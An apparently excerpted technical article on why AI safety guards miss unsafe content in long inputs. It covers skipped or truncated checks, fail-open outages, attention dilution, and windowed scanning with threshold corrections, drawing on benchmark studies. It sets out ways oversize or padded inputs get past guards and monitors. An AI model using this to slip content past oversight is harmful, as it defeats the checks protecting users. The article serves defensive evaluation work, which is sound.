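When a Model Armor filter finds a match in an input over its token limit, it returns MATCH_FOUND, as it would for a short input. If it finds no match, it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED with an explanation that the input exceeded the limit. "Skipped" is slightly misleading because the filter can evidently find matches in such an input, so "not fully inspected" would be more accurate.

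The biscuit recipes from the same-view argument show what goes wrong when an application has only two verdicts. After reading only the first page, the guard can correctly report that it found no peanuts. If the kitchen's software records this as "peanut-free", it applies a finding about one page to the whole recipe. With a third verdict, the software could request the second page or send the recipe to a cook.

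Adding a third verdict for inputs the guard skipped doesn't help if the application ignores it. Many developers would write code that blocks a request only when the guard reports a match, so every skipped input would pass.

The format of Model Armor's answer makes this mistake easy. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* reference lists two values for the overall match state, MATCH_FOUND and NO_MATCH_FOUND, and defines the second as "input passed all filters". By that definition, an input that the filters skipped also counts as having passed.

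The warning is in a separate field, which reads SUCCESS if all filters ran, PARTIAL if some did not, and FAILURE if none did. A safe application passes a request only when the first field is NO_MATCH_FOUND and the second is SUCCESS.

A filter can return "skipped" even after finding a match. Since September 2026, operators have been able to give Model Armor exclusion rules, lists of words and patterns meant to cancel false alarms. The service applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a filter finds a match in a longer input and no rule cancels it within that part, the filter returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED because Model Armor can't confirm how the rules would apply to the full text. An application that treats "skipped" as "safe" would then pass on the matched text.

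The code that connects a guard to an application can misread results too. The version history in *AI GCP Model Armor*, which covers the Model Armor plugin for Kong's gateway, lists a December 2025 fix for a fault that had left violations of the sensitive-data filter undetected. In April 2026, Kong changed the plugin to block results from unrecognised or new filters by default. That is a sensible rule for any guard whose maker may add new kinds of result, because developers can't write code for them in advance.

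A third verdict, logged separately, also lets the operator count how many requests reached the model without full inspection and decide whether that number is acceptable. If the application logs skipped inputs as safe instead, the recorded share of unsafe requests falls as users submit longer documents, and the guard appears to be doing well.

### Oversize requests in web firewalls

Web application firewalls have had the same problem for years. Such a firewall compares each request to a website with a set of rules and blocks the ones that look like attacks. AWS WAF, the firewall of Amazon's cloud business, does not inspect very large requests in full. For the body of a request, which holds any text or file that the user submits, AWS sets these limits:

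| Service that receives the request | Part of the body inspected |
|---|---|
| Application Load Balancer, AppSync | First 8 KB |
| CloudFront, API Gateway and several others, including Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway | First 16 KB by default, up to 64 KB |

The last service in the table connects AI agents to the tools they use, so these limits can also apply directly to AI traffic. For English text, 8 KB is about 2,000 tokens and 64 KB is about 16,000.

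AWS's *Body* explains that the service receiving a request sends the firewall only the part of the body within the limit. If the firewall allows the request, AWS sends all of it to the website, including the part the firewall never received. The guard view is then the first 8 KB, and the website, which corresponds to the protected model, receives the entire request.

Each firewall rule has a setting for oversize requests, with three options:

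- Continue applies the rule to the part that the firewall has.
- Match treats the request as if it fitted the rule, without examining it.
- No match treats the request as if it did not fit the rule, again without examining it, and moves on to the other rules.

Continue effectively truncates the request, and No match skips the check for that one rule. Whether a setting is safe depends on what the rule does with a match. Match rejects an oversize request if the rule blocks matching requests, but lets it through if the rule allows them, in which case No match is the cautious choice.

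Anyone who creates a rule in AWS's web console must choose one of the options. Outside the console, such as in configuration code, the default is Continue. A developer who has never considered oversize requests therefore gets truncation, the option that gives the least sign that anything is missing.

AWS advises customers to block requests over the limit unless they have a reason to allow them. The customer first adds narrow rules allowing the large requests the site needs, such as uploads to a particular page, and then adds a rule blocking all other requests over the limit. The customer places this blocking rule before rule groups from other suppliers, which may treat oversize requests differently. AWS notes that the firewall can't inspect all of an oversize request that the customer allows.

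This advice suits a website where large requests are rare and come through a few known pages. It works less well for an assistant that people use mainly to read long documents, because the exception would cover much of its ordinary traffic. The assistant's operator can't rely on blocking long inputs and needs a way to inspect them.

### What a higher limit costs

If the guard's limit were at least as high as the model's, nothing would go unread. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, tried the equivalent for its firewall on 5 December 2025, after a security flaw was disclosed in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall was holding up to 128 KB of each request's body for analysis, while websites built with the related framework Next.js accept up to 1 MB by default. It therefore began raising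 the firewall's limit to 1 MB.

The higher limit made the firewall flag many more harmless requests. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) describes a "surge in false positives", especially from two of its standard sets of rules, which disrupted customers' traffic. Cloudflare kept the 1 MB limit for free accounts, where false positives had not increased, and returned paying customers to 8 KB or 128 KB depending on their plan, though they can still ask for 1 MB. If a customer stays at 8 KB and their site accepts requests of up to 1 MB, the firewall inspects less than 1% of the largest requests.

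Cloudflare doesn't report how large the surge was, and its rules are not language models, so we can't use the episode to predict how many false positives a guard with a higher limit would produce. But for both rules and guard models, a threshold that works well on short inputs may not work on long ones, because longer text is more likely to contain something that resembles an attack. Anyone who raises a guard's limit should measure its false positives again at the new length.

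Screening long inputs with a larger guard can also be expensive, even when few inputs are long. For example, suppose 980 of 1,000 requests have 500 tokens each and the other 20 have 50,000 each. The long requests are 2% of the total but contain 67% of the tokens. If the larger guard costs ten times as much per token, they account for 95% of the screening cost.

Guards can differ in size by much more than that. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes a Meta guard with 12 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2. A larger guard does not necessarily have a longer context window, so the operator has to check both figures.

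### Timeouts and outages

A guard can also fail to finish checking a short input because it crashes, loses its connection or times out. The operator must then choose between failing open, which sends the request on unchecked, and failing closed, which blocks it.

Suppliers have chosen different defaults. Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The service returns status code 200, which normally means success, and the field for the filter's results contains the error message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. An application that does can still fail closed by withholding the unfiltered response from the user.

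Amazon's load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among a website's servers, fails closed by default. If the firewall doesn't respond, the load balancer returns an error instead of forwarding the request, though customers can switch it to failing open, according to AWS's *Integrations for your Application Load Balancer*. By contrast, Check Point's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* explains that the company's firewall fails open by default under load or after an error, so that traffic continues without interruption.

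Tools that connect applications to guards need a similar setting. The library from Mend, a software security company, lets a request continue by default when a check fails to run. It reports that the check found no violation and records the failure in a separate marker, so a developer who reads only the first result will again mistake an unchecked input for a safe one. The library's strict setting turns the failure into an error. TrueFoundry's gateway uses one setting for both violations and guard failures, and its "Enforce" option blocks the request in either case.

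The argument for failing open is availability. A service that fails closed works only when both the model and the guard are running. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the service is available 99.8% of the time, so it is down about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 for the model alone.

When part of Amazon's London region failed in August 2020, the consultancy Cloudsoft was running a service behind Amazon's load balancer. About a third of user requests returned errors for half an hour, even though Cloudsoft had spread the service over several data centre zones to survive such a fault.

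Cloudflare's attempt to raise its limit also led to an outage. Engineers turned off an internal testing tool that could not handle the larger size, which triggered an old bug. For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors.

A Cloudflare outage in November 2025 lasted more than two hours and began with a faulty update to a machine-learning classifier that identifies bots. Cloudflare concludes in *Code Orange* (2025) that it should not have dropped traffic by default when the classifier failed. It now plans to let traffic pass unscored in such cases, and some of its services will probably let customers choose whether to pass or drop it.

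A rough calculation shows why an operator might agree. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its guard goes down for 25 minutes. If the service fails closed, it turns away about 17,000 harmless requests. If it fails open, about two harmful ones reach the model unchecked, and the model may refuse them anyway. Failing open is clearly better if the guard screens for rude language, but two unchecked requests may be too many if it screens for help with biological weapons.

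Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, recommends deciding before any outage whether each check should fail open or closed. It suggests that safety-critical checks, such as those that remove personal data, fail closed, and that minor ones, such as those that adjust tone, fail open. An operator can also make failing closed less disruptive by running a spare copy of the guard, or by queueing requests for a few seconds while the guard restarts.

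The calculation assumes that harmful requests arrive at random. That is reasonable for most outages, because outsiders seldom know when a guard will go down, but not for long inputs, which anyone can submit at any time. An operator who accepts failing open during rare outages should therefore not do the same for inputs that exceed the guard's limit. Model Armor returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED for both excessive length and server errors, so an application has to read the accompanying message to treat them differently.

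Timeouts are harder to classify because they can result from either cause. If a guard needs 0.05 milliseconds per token and the application waits 200 milliseconds, every input above 4,000 tokens will time out, even if the guard's context window is far longer. If the application fails open, the timeout becomes an undocumented length limit, and longer inputs go unchecked. Senders may also be able to slow the guard for everyone by submitting inputs that take a lot of computation, as in the denial-of-service attacks on network monitors. An operator can address the timeouts caused by length by measuring how the guard's running time grows with input length, setting an explicit limit below the point where it times out, and splitting or rejecting anything longer. The remaining timeouts will then mostly come from faults or overload.

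## Why do guards miss unsafe content in long inputs they can read in full?

Suppose the operator has dealt with length limits and timeouts, so the guard processes every word of the employee's contract. The guard view and the model view then match, so a perfect judge could always reach the right verdict. Real guards still miss many unsafe passages in long texts because they give the evidence too little weight. Chen and colleagues measured this failure in the most detail.

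### A short passage in a long text

Chen and colleagues took short texts that existing safety benchmarks label safe or unsafe, and padded each with extracts from English Wikipedia. They first discarded any extract that one of several guards flagged, so the correct verdict on each long text was the label of the short passage inside it. The padded texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling at each step. The labelled passage came at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. Of the 30,400 texts in the test, 17,600 contained an unsafe passage.

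Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points from the shortest texts to the longest. The table shows some of the guards, and its last two columns give safe recall (the share of safe texts that the guard passes).

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
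| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 56.5% | 39.3% | 10.3% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| Mean of all 15 results | 73.1% | 43.8% | 23.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

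The 15 results come from 13 models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard appear in both strict and loose settings and so count twice in the mean. The mean falls steadily as texts get longer, but three guards recovered slightly on the longest texts, NemotronGuard V2 the most.

Losses also varied widely between guards, with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard losing 15 points and WildGuard losing 86. Some of WildGuard's loss has little to do with its ability to recognize unsafe content. At 32,768 words, the researchers could not parse about 40% of its outputs and counted them as wrong. The longest texts also did not fit in its context window, because 32,768 English words come to more than 40,000 tokens and the Mistral model it is built on has a window of about 32,000. These problems cannot explain most of the decline, though, because the guards' mean recall had already fallen by 29 points at 4,096 words, or about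 5,500 tokens.

### A shift towards "safe"

Average safe recall rose by only 1.3 points according to the study's table of results, though it is a fall of the same size in the paper's text. This average combines rises in 11 of the 15 results with falls in the other four. Chen and colleagues attribute the falls to outputs that their software could not interpret.

On long texts, Qwen3Guard-Gen answers "safe" more often, as if its threshold had been raised, but it also becomes worse at distinguishing unsafe texts from safe ones. Lowering the threshold for long texts could therefore recover only some of the lost recall. The guard's two settings give a rough idea of how much. At 256 words, the loose setting flagged 56.5% of unsafe texts and 3.6% of safe ones. At 32,768 words, the strict setting had a similar false positive rate, 4.8%, but flagged only 33.5% of unsafe texts. Recall at a similar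 false positive rate thus fell by 23 points, about half of the 46 points lost when the loose setting was used at both lengths.

### Dilution and length

Adding harmless text makes the input longer and reduces the share of it that is unsafe, which is called dilution. An unsafe passage of 100 words makes up 39% of a 256-word text and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of 8,800 texts that contained only one unsafe passage, repeated up to the same lengths, so that length increased without dilution.

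Mean recall fell 18 points on the repeated passages, from 85.4% to 67.5%, and 51 points on the texts padded with Wikipedia, from 76.0% to 25.1%. Dilution therefore seems to reduce recall more than length does. Consistent with this, the guards flagged 73.7% of the padded prompts in which the unsafe passage made up at least half of the words, and 31.7% of those in which it made up less than 0.5%.

The control isn't perfect, because users would rarely submit hundreds of copies of one passage. Even so, an 18-point loss is surprising when every part of the input is unsafe. Overfull context windows and unreadable outputs may account for some of it, but length itself can make language models perform worse. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models short problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects,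 with irrelevant text between the information and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the information word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or prevented the model from attending to it. The models were not guards, but many guards are versions of the same models with extra training.

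### How attention turns into a verdict

Chen and colleagues propose a chain of three steps from dilution to a wrong verdict. It begins with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. In each layer of the network, components called attention heads give every token a score that reflects its relevance to the token they are processing. If the scores are e₁ to eₙ, token k receives the weight

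αₖ = exp(eₖ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).

An attention head sets its weights with a function called softmax, which makes them add up to 1, so every token added to the text takes some weight away from the others. Suppose that each token in a 100-token unsafe passage receives 50 times the weight of a harmless token. With 200 harmless tokens around it, the passage gets 96% of the attention. With 40,000, it gets 11%, even though each of its tokens still receives 50 times the weight of a harmless one.

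*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this loss is unavoidable if the text is long enough. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token can receive more than exp(δ)/n of the attention in a text of n tokens. The researchers measured an average δ of 5.7 in the small model Gemma 2B on a 4,000-token sample of code. At that value, one token in a text of 40,000 can receive at most 0.7% of the attention. But δ was 14.8 in the most selective head, so high that the formula sets no useful limit at this length. The proof therefore shows that attention must eventually spread out, but not that it has done so in every head by 32,768 words.

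To check what happens in practice, Chen and colleagues examined six guards. A guard of this kind produces its verdict at the last token of its input, so the researchers measured how that token's attention was divided. They found the following changes on unsafe texts as the length rose from 256 to 32,768 words:

1. **Attention to the unsafe passage fell.** It dropped to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the Wikipedia text took up the difference. The texts grew 128-fold, so the guards still attended to the passage far more than its share of the words would suggest.
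2. **The margin shrank.** Before answering, the guard computes a score for each possible word. The margin is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", or for whichever words the guard uses. Its average fell in all six guards.
3. **The verdict flipped.** The guard answers "unsafe" only when the margin is above zero. As the margins shrank, those of many unsafe texts crossed zero, so the guard called them safe.

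On the repeated passages, attention to unsafe text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margins did not shrink systematically.

In each guard, the 5% of attention heads that attended most to the unsafe passage accounted for between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received. Chen and colleagues also compared each guard with the general-purpose model it was built from. Mostly the same heads attended to the passage in both, but more strongly in the guard. Safety training seems to have strengthened an existing ability to find relevant text.

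### Evidence that attention matters

The evidence for this chain includes correlations and experiments. Chen and colleagues computed average attention, average margin and recall for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths, which gave 48 sets of values. After they controlled for length, attention still correlated with margin (0.65), and margin with recall (0.83). These correlations are consistent with attention driving the verdict, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't establish causation, because an unmeasured factor could affect all three quantities. The calculation also pools different guards, so some of the correlation may come from lasting differences between them rather than from changes within each guard as texts grow.

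Stronger evidence comes from the experiments, where recall rose by 22 points when the researchers left only the unsafe passage visible. The surrounding text therefore causes misses, but the result doesn't show how, because hiding that text changes much more than attention.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the whole text and changed only attention. They selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe passage, multiplied the weight these heads gave it at the last token, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Recall rose by 1.5 points when the weight was multiplied by two, 3.8 by four, and 6.4 by eight. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly, so attention in the selected heads influences the verdict. But the gain was much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the surrounding text, so much of the damage probably occurs in other heads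 or through another mechanism.

### Where the passage lies

Guards are more likely to miss an unsafe passage in the middle of a long text than one at the start or end. Chen and colleagues found that the difference in recall was 7 points in 256-word prompts and 31 points in 16,384-word prompts. When the guards judged a model's response instead of a prompt, they did best at every length if the unsafe passage came first.

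Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found a different pattern when they gave three general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments and asked which were harmful. The models usually did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last third. An operator therefore cannot assume that all models overlook the same part of a text.

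Ghorbanpour and Fraser also tested another form of dilution by scattering a fixed number of harmful sentences through a list and then adding harmless ones. As the list grew, the models missed more of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they picked out were harmless. They still reported roughly the right number of harmful sentences but often chose the wrong ones. In another test, the researchers varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. The models found harmful sentences more reliably as the share rose, but the balance between missing harmful sentences and mislabelling harmless ones was best at about 25%. Above that share, the models mislabelled more of the harmless sentences.

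Implicit harm was harder to detect than explicit harm, even when the text was short. When the model Qwen 2.5 judged sentences from a set of offensive posts one at a time, it caught 87% of the explicitly offensive sentences and 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. Average recall across many kinds of unsafe passages can therefore be much higher than recall for implicit harm.

### Verdicts that change when documents are added

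Long texts often reach a guard through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how harmless documents affect five guards: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It compared the guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia extracts added to each question.

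Adding the extracts to the question changed 11% of the guards' verdicts on average, ranging from 3% for the least affected guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. In 72% of these changes, the guard passed a question it had correctly flagged without the extracts. When the guards judged other models' responses to the questions, adding the extracts to the question changed 8% of the verdicts, even though the responses stayed the same.

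Adding a single extract caused most of the changed verdicts, and increasing the number to ten changed few more. The researchers conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. This agrees with the finding that guards lose much less recall when an unsafe passage is repeated than when it is padded, but simple dilution doesn't fit the pattern very well either. Adding one extract of at least 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, to a 15-word question reduces the question's share of the text from 100% to about 8%, and nine more reduce it to less than 1%. If the share alone mattered, the later extracts should also have changed many verdicts. They did make some guards' changes more harmful. The proportion of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts that were new mistakes rose from 55% with one extract to 95% with ten.

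Another possibility is that guards associate encyclopedic prose with safety. Encyclopedic extracts also changed about 14% of the verdicts on 1,569 harmless questions, chosen because guards often flag them by mistake. Two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. The extracts thus made "safe" verdicts more likely for both harmful and harmless questions.

This raises a doubt about the results of Chen and colleagues, who also used Wikipedia as harmless filler. They repeated their test with six guards and three other kinds of filler. From the shortest to the longest texts, unsafe recall fell by 41 points in real chat conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia. Recall for the same guards fell by 50 points in the main test, though that test used a larger set of passages. English encyclopedic prose may make the problem somewhat worse, but guards also miss unsafe passages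 in quite different kinds of text.

Two simple remedies did little in the study by She and colleagues. Setting gpt-oss-120B to reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for responses. Instructing the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in most cases, but for four of the five guards, new mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining changes on harmful questions.

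### Internal representations of long texts

A guard can also fail on long texts because its examples of safe and unsafe content are short. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines kNNGuard, a guard that needs no training. kNNGuard passes each text through an ordinary language model and records the hidden states at the last token, which are lists of numbers computed in the model's layers. It compares them with the stored hidden states of 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, and the 13 nearest examples vote on the verdict. A second part makes a similar comparison using a small separate model, MiniLM, which turns each text into a single list of numbers called an embedding. The guard then combines the two scores.

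Ronchetti measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a guard gives a randomly chosen unsafe text a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's collection of labelled prompts, the part of kNNGuard that uses hidden states had an AUROC of 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for texts of more than 1,000. On HaluBench, where the guard has to check whether an answer agrees with a source passage, AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.556. Changing the guard's threshold cannot reverse these falls, because AUROC measures how well the guard ranks texts and does not depend on a threshold.

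Ronchetti attributes these failures to three causes and tests a change to the guard for each. The table shows the average results for two models on texts longer than 1,000 tokens. Each row adds one change to those in the row above.

| Version of the guard | Aegis 2.0, hidden states | Aegis 2.0, embeddings | Aegis 2.0, combined | HaluBench, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with short examples | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 | 0.556 |
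| Long examples for long texts | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.607 |
| Embedding of the whole text | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.607 |
| Scores from many points in the text | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.562 |

The hidden states of long texts differ from those of short ones, so a guard that compares long texts with short examples can misjudge them. Giving one such guard a second set of examples, used only for longer texts, raised its score on Aegis 2.0 from 0.554 to 0.722. This is good evidence that the short examples matched longer texts poorly, but length may not be the only reason. On HaluBench, the short and long examples came from different datasets, so their subjects differed too. The drift there also did not grow steadily with length, since texts of 257 to 1,000 tokens were less similar to the short examples than texts of more than 1,000 tokens were.

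*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that position in a conversation and text length were enough to score between 0.91 and 0.98 on a standard test for prompt injections, without any data from inside the model. A classifier can therefore learn to rely on length instead of content. The audit cites this study in support of drift, but the study did not establish drift, so the case for drift in kNNGuard rests on the audit's own measurements.

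MiniLM reads only the first 256 tokens. In HaluBench, the question and answer come after the source passage, so MiniLM received neither in any text of more than 1,000 tokens. This truncation was a view mismatch, but replacing MiniLM with a model that reads the whole text did not help, because comparing embeddings is too crude a way to check whether an answer follows from a passage. On HaluBench, this method performed close to chance at every length, even on short texts that MiniLM could read in full.

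A guard can miss unsafe content because it reduces thousands of tokens to the hidden states at the last one, where a single unsafe sentence may leave little trace. Ronchetti instead recorded the hidden states at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores. This raised the result on Aegis 2.0 from 0.722 to 0.828. It lowered the result on HaluBench, because the answer comes at the end and the model computes the earlier hidden states before it reaches the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, to keep a long text from diluting the signal.

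The audit covers two models with about 4 billion parameters each and texts of up to 6,459 tokens, so it can't show how much each cause matters in larger guards or in the far longer texts that Chen and colleagues used.

### Synthetic texts and real documents

The main weakness of the study by Chen and colleagues is that its long texts are artificial. Any harmful content is in one continuous passage, surrounded by extracts that were not written to go with it, although in half of the texts the extracts cover similar subjects. In real documents, harm may run through the whole text or lie in several sentences that look innocent individually.

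Dilution matters less when harm runs through the whole text. Ronchetti found that the first, middle and last 256 tokens of long Aegis 2.0 prompts were about equally useful for recognising harm, which is why MiniLM did well on them despite reading only the beginning. An operator whose unsafe inputs resemble these would probably see a smaller loss than 50 points. A guard can therefore score well on a benchmark of long prompts even if it cannot find one unsafe paragraph in a contract.

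Harm scattered across a document could be harder for guards to detect than harm in a single passage. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found dilution when harmful sentences were scattered, but each of those sentences was harmful by itself, and they tested general-purpose models on unconnected sentences. Neither study measured how well guards recognise harm that appears only when a reader combines distant parts of a document.

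The filtered Wikipedia text may make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. Contracts, medical records and news reports contain harmless mentions of violence, drugs and crime, which guards sometimes flag. Chen and colleagues removed any extract flagged by the guards they used as filters, so their figures for safe recall probably don't apply to such documents.

A missed passage does not always lead to harm. The study did not test whether a protected model would act on an unsafe request in the middle of a long encyclopedia extract, and dilution may affect that model too. Long jailbreak prompts are a more direct test because they were written to make a model comply. On one published set, the mean recall of six guards fell from 93% for the shortest prompts to 39% for the longest, although one guard failed mainly because its answers were in the wrong format.

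An operator can get a more relevant figure by inserting labelled unsafe passages, some whole and some scattered in pieces, into documents like those its users submit. The test should also include the same documents without those passages, so that the operator can measure false positives as well as recall at each length.

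## Does splitting a long input into windows solve the problem?

Splitting a long input into windows avoids truncation, because the guard processes every part of the text. It also reduces dilution, because an unsafe passage makes up a larger share of a short window than of a long document. In tests, guards catch many of the passages they miss without splitting. But splitting also creates many more chances for a false alarm, and the guard never classifies the text as a whole.

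### Window length, stride and coverage

Let L be the length of the input in tokens, W the length of each window, and S the stride, the distance between the starts of successive windows. If S equals W, the windows lie end to end. If S is smaller, they overlap. An input longer than one window needs

N = ⌈(L − W)/S⌉ + 1

windows, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For the 10,000-token contract, with W = 512 and S = 256, (L − W)/S is about 37.1. That rounds up to 38, so the guard scans 39 windows.

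Overlap matters because a boundary can cut an unsafe passage in two, as happened to the string "phf" when it arrived in separate packets. Twenty windows without overlap would cover the contract, but their 19 boundaries would cut a 100-token passage at 19% of its possible positions (1,881 of 9,901).

With overlapping windows, any passage of up to W − S + 1 tokens fits whole in at least one window. Windows start every S tokens, so the last window that starts at or before the passage's first token starts at most S − 1 tokens before it. This leaves room for at least W − S + 1 tokens of the passage. For the contract, the guaranteed length is 257 tokens. A passage of 258 to 512 tokens may also fit, depending on where it falls, but a longer one never does.

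| Stride (W = 512, L = 10,000) | Windows | Longest passage sure to lie whole in one window | Tokens processed, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20 | 1 token | 1.0 times |
| 256 | 39 | 257 tokens | 2.0 times |
| 128 | 76 | 385 tokens | 3.9 times |
| 64 | 150 | 449 tokens | 7.7 times |

Halving the stride roughly doubles the computation, and each halving adds less to the guarantee than the one before. The delay can grow more slowly than the computation because the guard can process the windows in parallel.

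*HaloGuard 1.0* suggests a stride of half the window. In its example, a guard with a 4,096-token window and a 2,048-token stride needs about four passes for a 10,000-token input, which matches the formula. The operator can change the stride without retraining the guard. The window length is harder to change, because HaloGuard's training inputs were at most 1,200 tokens long. A 4,096-token window is more than three times that length and leaves more room for harmless text to dilute an unsafe passage.

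### How false positives accumulate

The usual aggregation rule flags the whole input if the guard flags any window. One mistake is then enough to block a harmless document. Suppose the guard wrongly flags a share p of harmless windows, and its mistakes are independent of one another. It passes all N windows of a harmless document with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so its false positive rate for documents is

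1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a guard wrongly flags each harmless window with probability p = 1%, independently of the others, and one flag blocks the whole contract, it would block about 32% of harmless contracts split into 39 windows. The same guard would block only 1% of harmless short prompts, which fit in one window.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured this effect in DeFuse, a small detector for prompt injections that take effect only when a later condition is met. DeFuse scans windows of 15 words with a stride of 5 and gives the document the score of its highest-scoring window. The researchers ran it at a fixed threshold on harmless extracts from a collection of emails. The last column of the table gives the false-positive rate expected for longer extracts if the windows were independent, calculated from the rate for 20-word extracts.

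| Length of harmless text | Windows | Measured false positive rate | Rate if windows were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 words | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 250 words | 48 | 58.4% | 80% |
| 500 words | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 words | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than they would if windows triggered the guard independently. Neighbouring DeFuse windows share ten of their 15 words, so a harmless phrase that triggers one window will often trigger the next, but one flag is already enough to block the document. Windows that don't overlap are also related, because they share a subject and a style. For example, a crime novel may trigger a guard in many places, while a gardening guide may not trigger it at all.

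These relationships make the exact rate hard to predict, but it has limits. If all the windows in a document always received the same verdict, the document rate would equal the window rate, which is 1% in the contract example. The rate can't exceed N × p, which is 39% for the contract, no matter how the mistakes are related.

A threshold tested on short text can therefore fail badly on long text. The DeFuse researchers chose a threshold that should flag 5% of harmless emails and applied it to other kinds of writing. On 100-word extracts, it flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of harmless texts. On full-length documents, it flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of government reports, which averaged 1,335 windows each.

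DeFuse could still tell harmless documents from those with an injection. At 2,000 words its AUROC was 0.998, and with a threshold high enough to pass all 500 harmless texts, it still caught 96.8% of those with an injection. It also did equally well wherever the injection was, whereas guards that read a long text in one piece tend to miss passages in the middle. DeFuse's problem was therefore its threshold, and raising the threshold for longer documents would solve most of it.

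### Adjusting the threshold or the aggregation rule

To keep the false positive rate for documents at a target α, an operator can lower the rate for each window to

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N),

again assuming independence. For a 1% target and 39 windows, this is 0.026%, or about one harmless window in 3,900. Dividing α by N gives almost the same figure and works however the windows' mistakes are related. Statisticians call this division the Bonferroni correction. *TextSeal* (2026) applies it when searching a text for watermarks, the statistical traces that a developer can build into a language model's writing. The search tests many stretches of each text, and the correction limits the risk of falsely accusing a human writer, however long the text is.

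The stricter threshold lowers recall. The drop is small for DeFuse because it scores harmful and harmless texts very differently, but many guards separate them less well. Aegis-Guard-D already missed more than half of unsafe prompts at a 1% false positive rate, and it would presumably miss far more at 0.026%. A threshold that rises with length also makes the same passage easier to miss in a longer document, which is part of the problem that splitting was supposed to solve.

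An operator needs tens of thousands of harmless windows to estimate an error rate of one in 3,900, and a guard that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust. Because real windows are related, both formulas are usually stricter than necessary. An operator can avoid assumptions about independence by measuring false positives on whole harmless documents of each length.

Another option is to change the aggregation rule so that the application blocks the contract only if the guard flags at least two windows. This would cut the false positive rate from 32% to about 6% if the guard's errors on different windows were independent. The real improvement would be smaller because the guard tends to make the same mistakes on overlapping windows. The rule could also miss an unsafe passage that only one window contains in full.

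Ronchetti averaged the two highest scores, which gives one unusual window less influence than taking the highest score alone. On long prompts from Aegis 2.0, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.815 for the highest score alone. The difference is too small to show that one rule is generally better. Kramár and colleagues tested a method that scores individual tokens, averages the scores over every stretch of a fixed length, and takes the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, and text outside the highest-scoring stretch cannot dilute the result.

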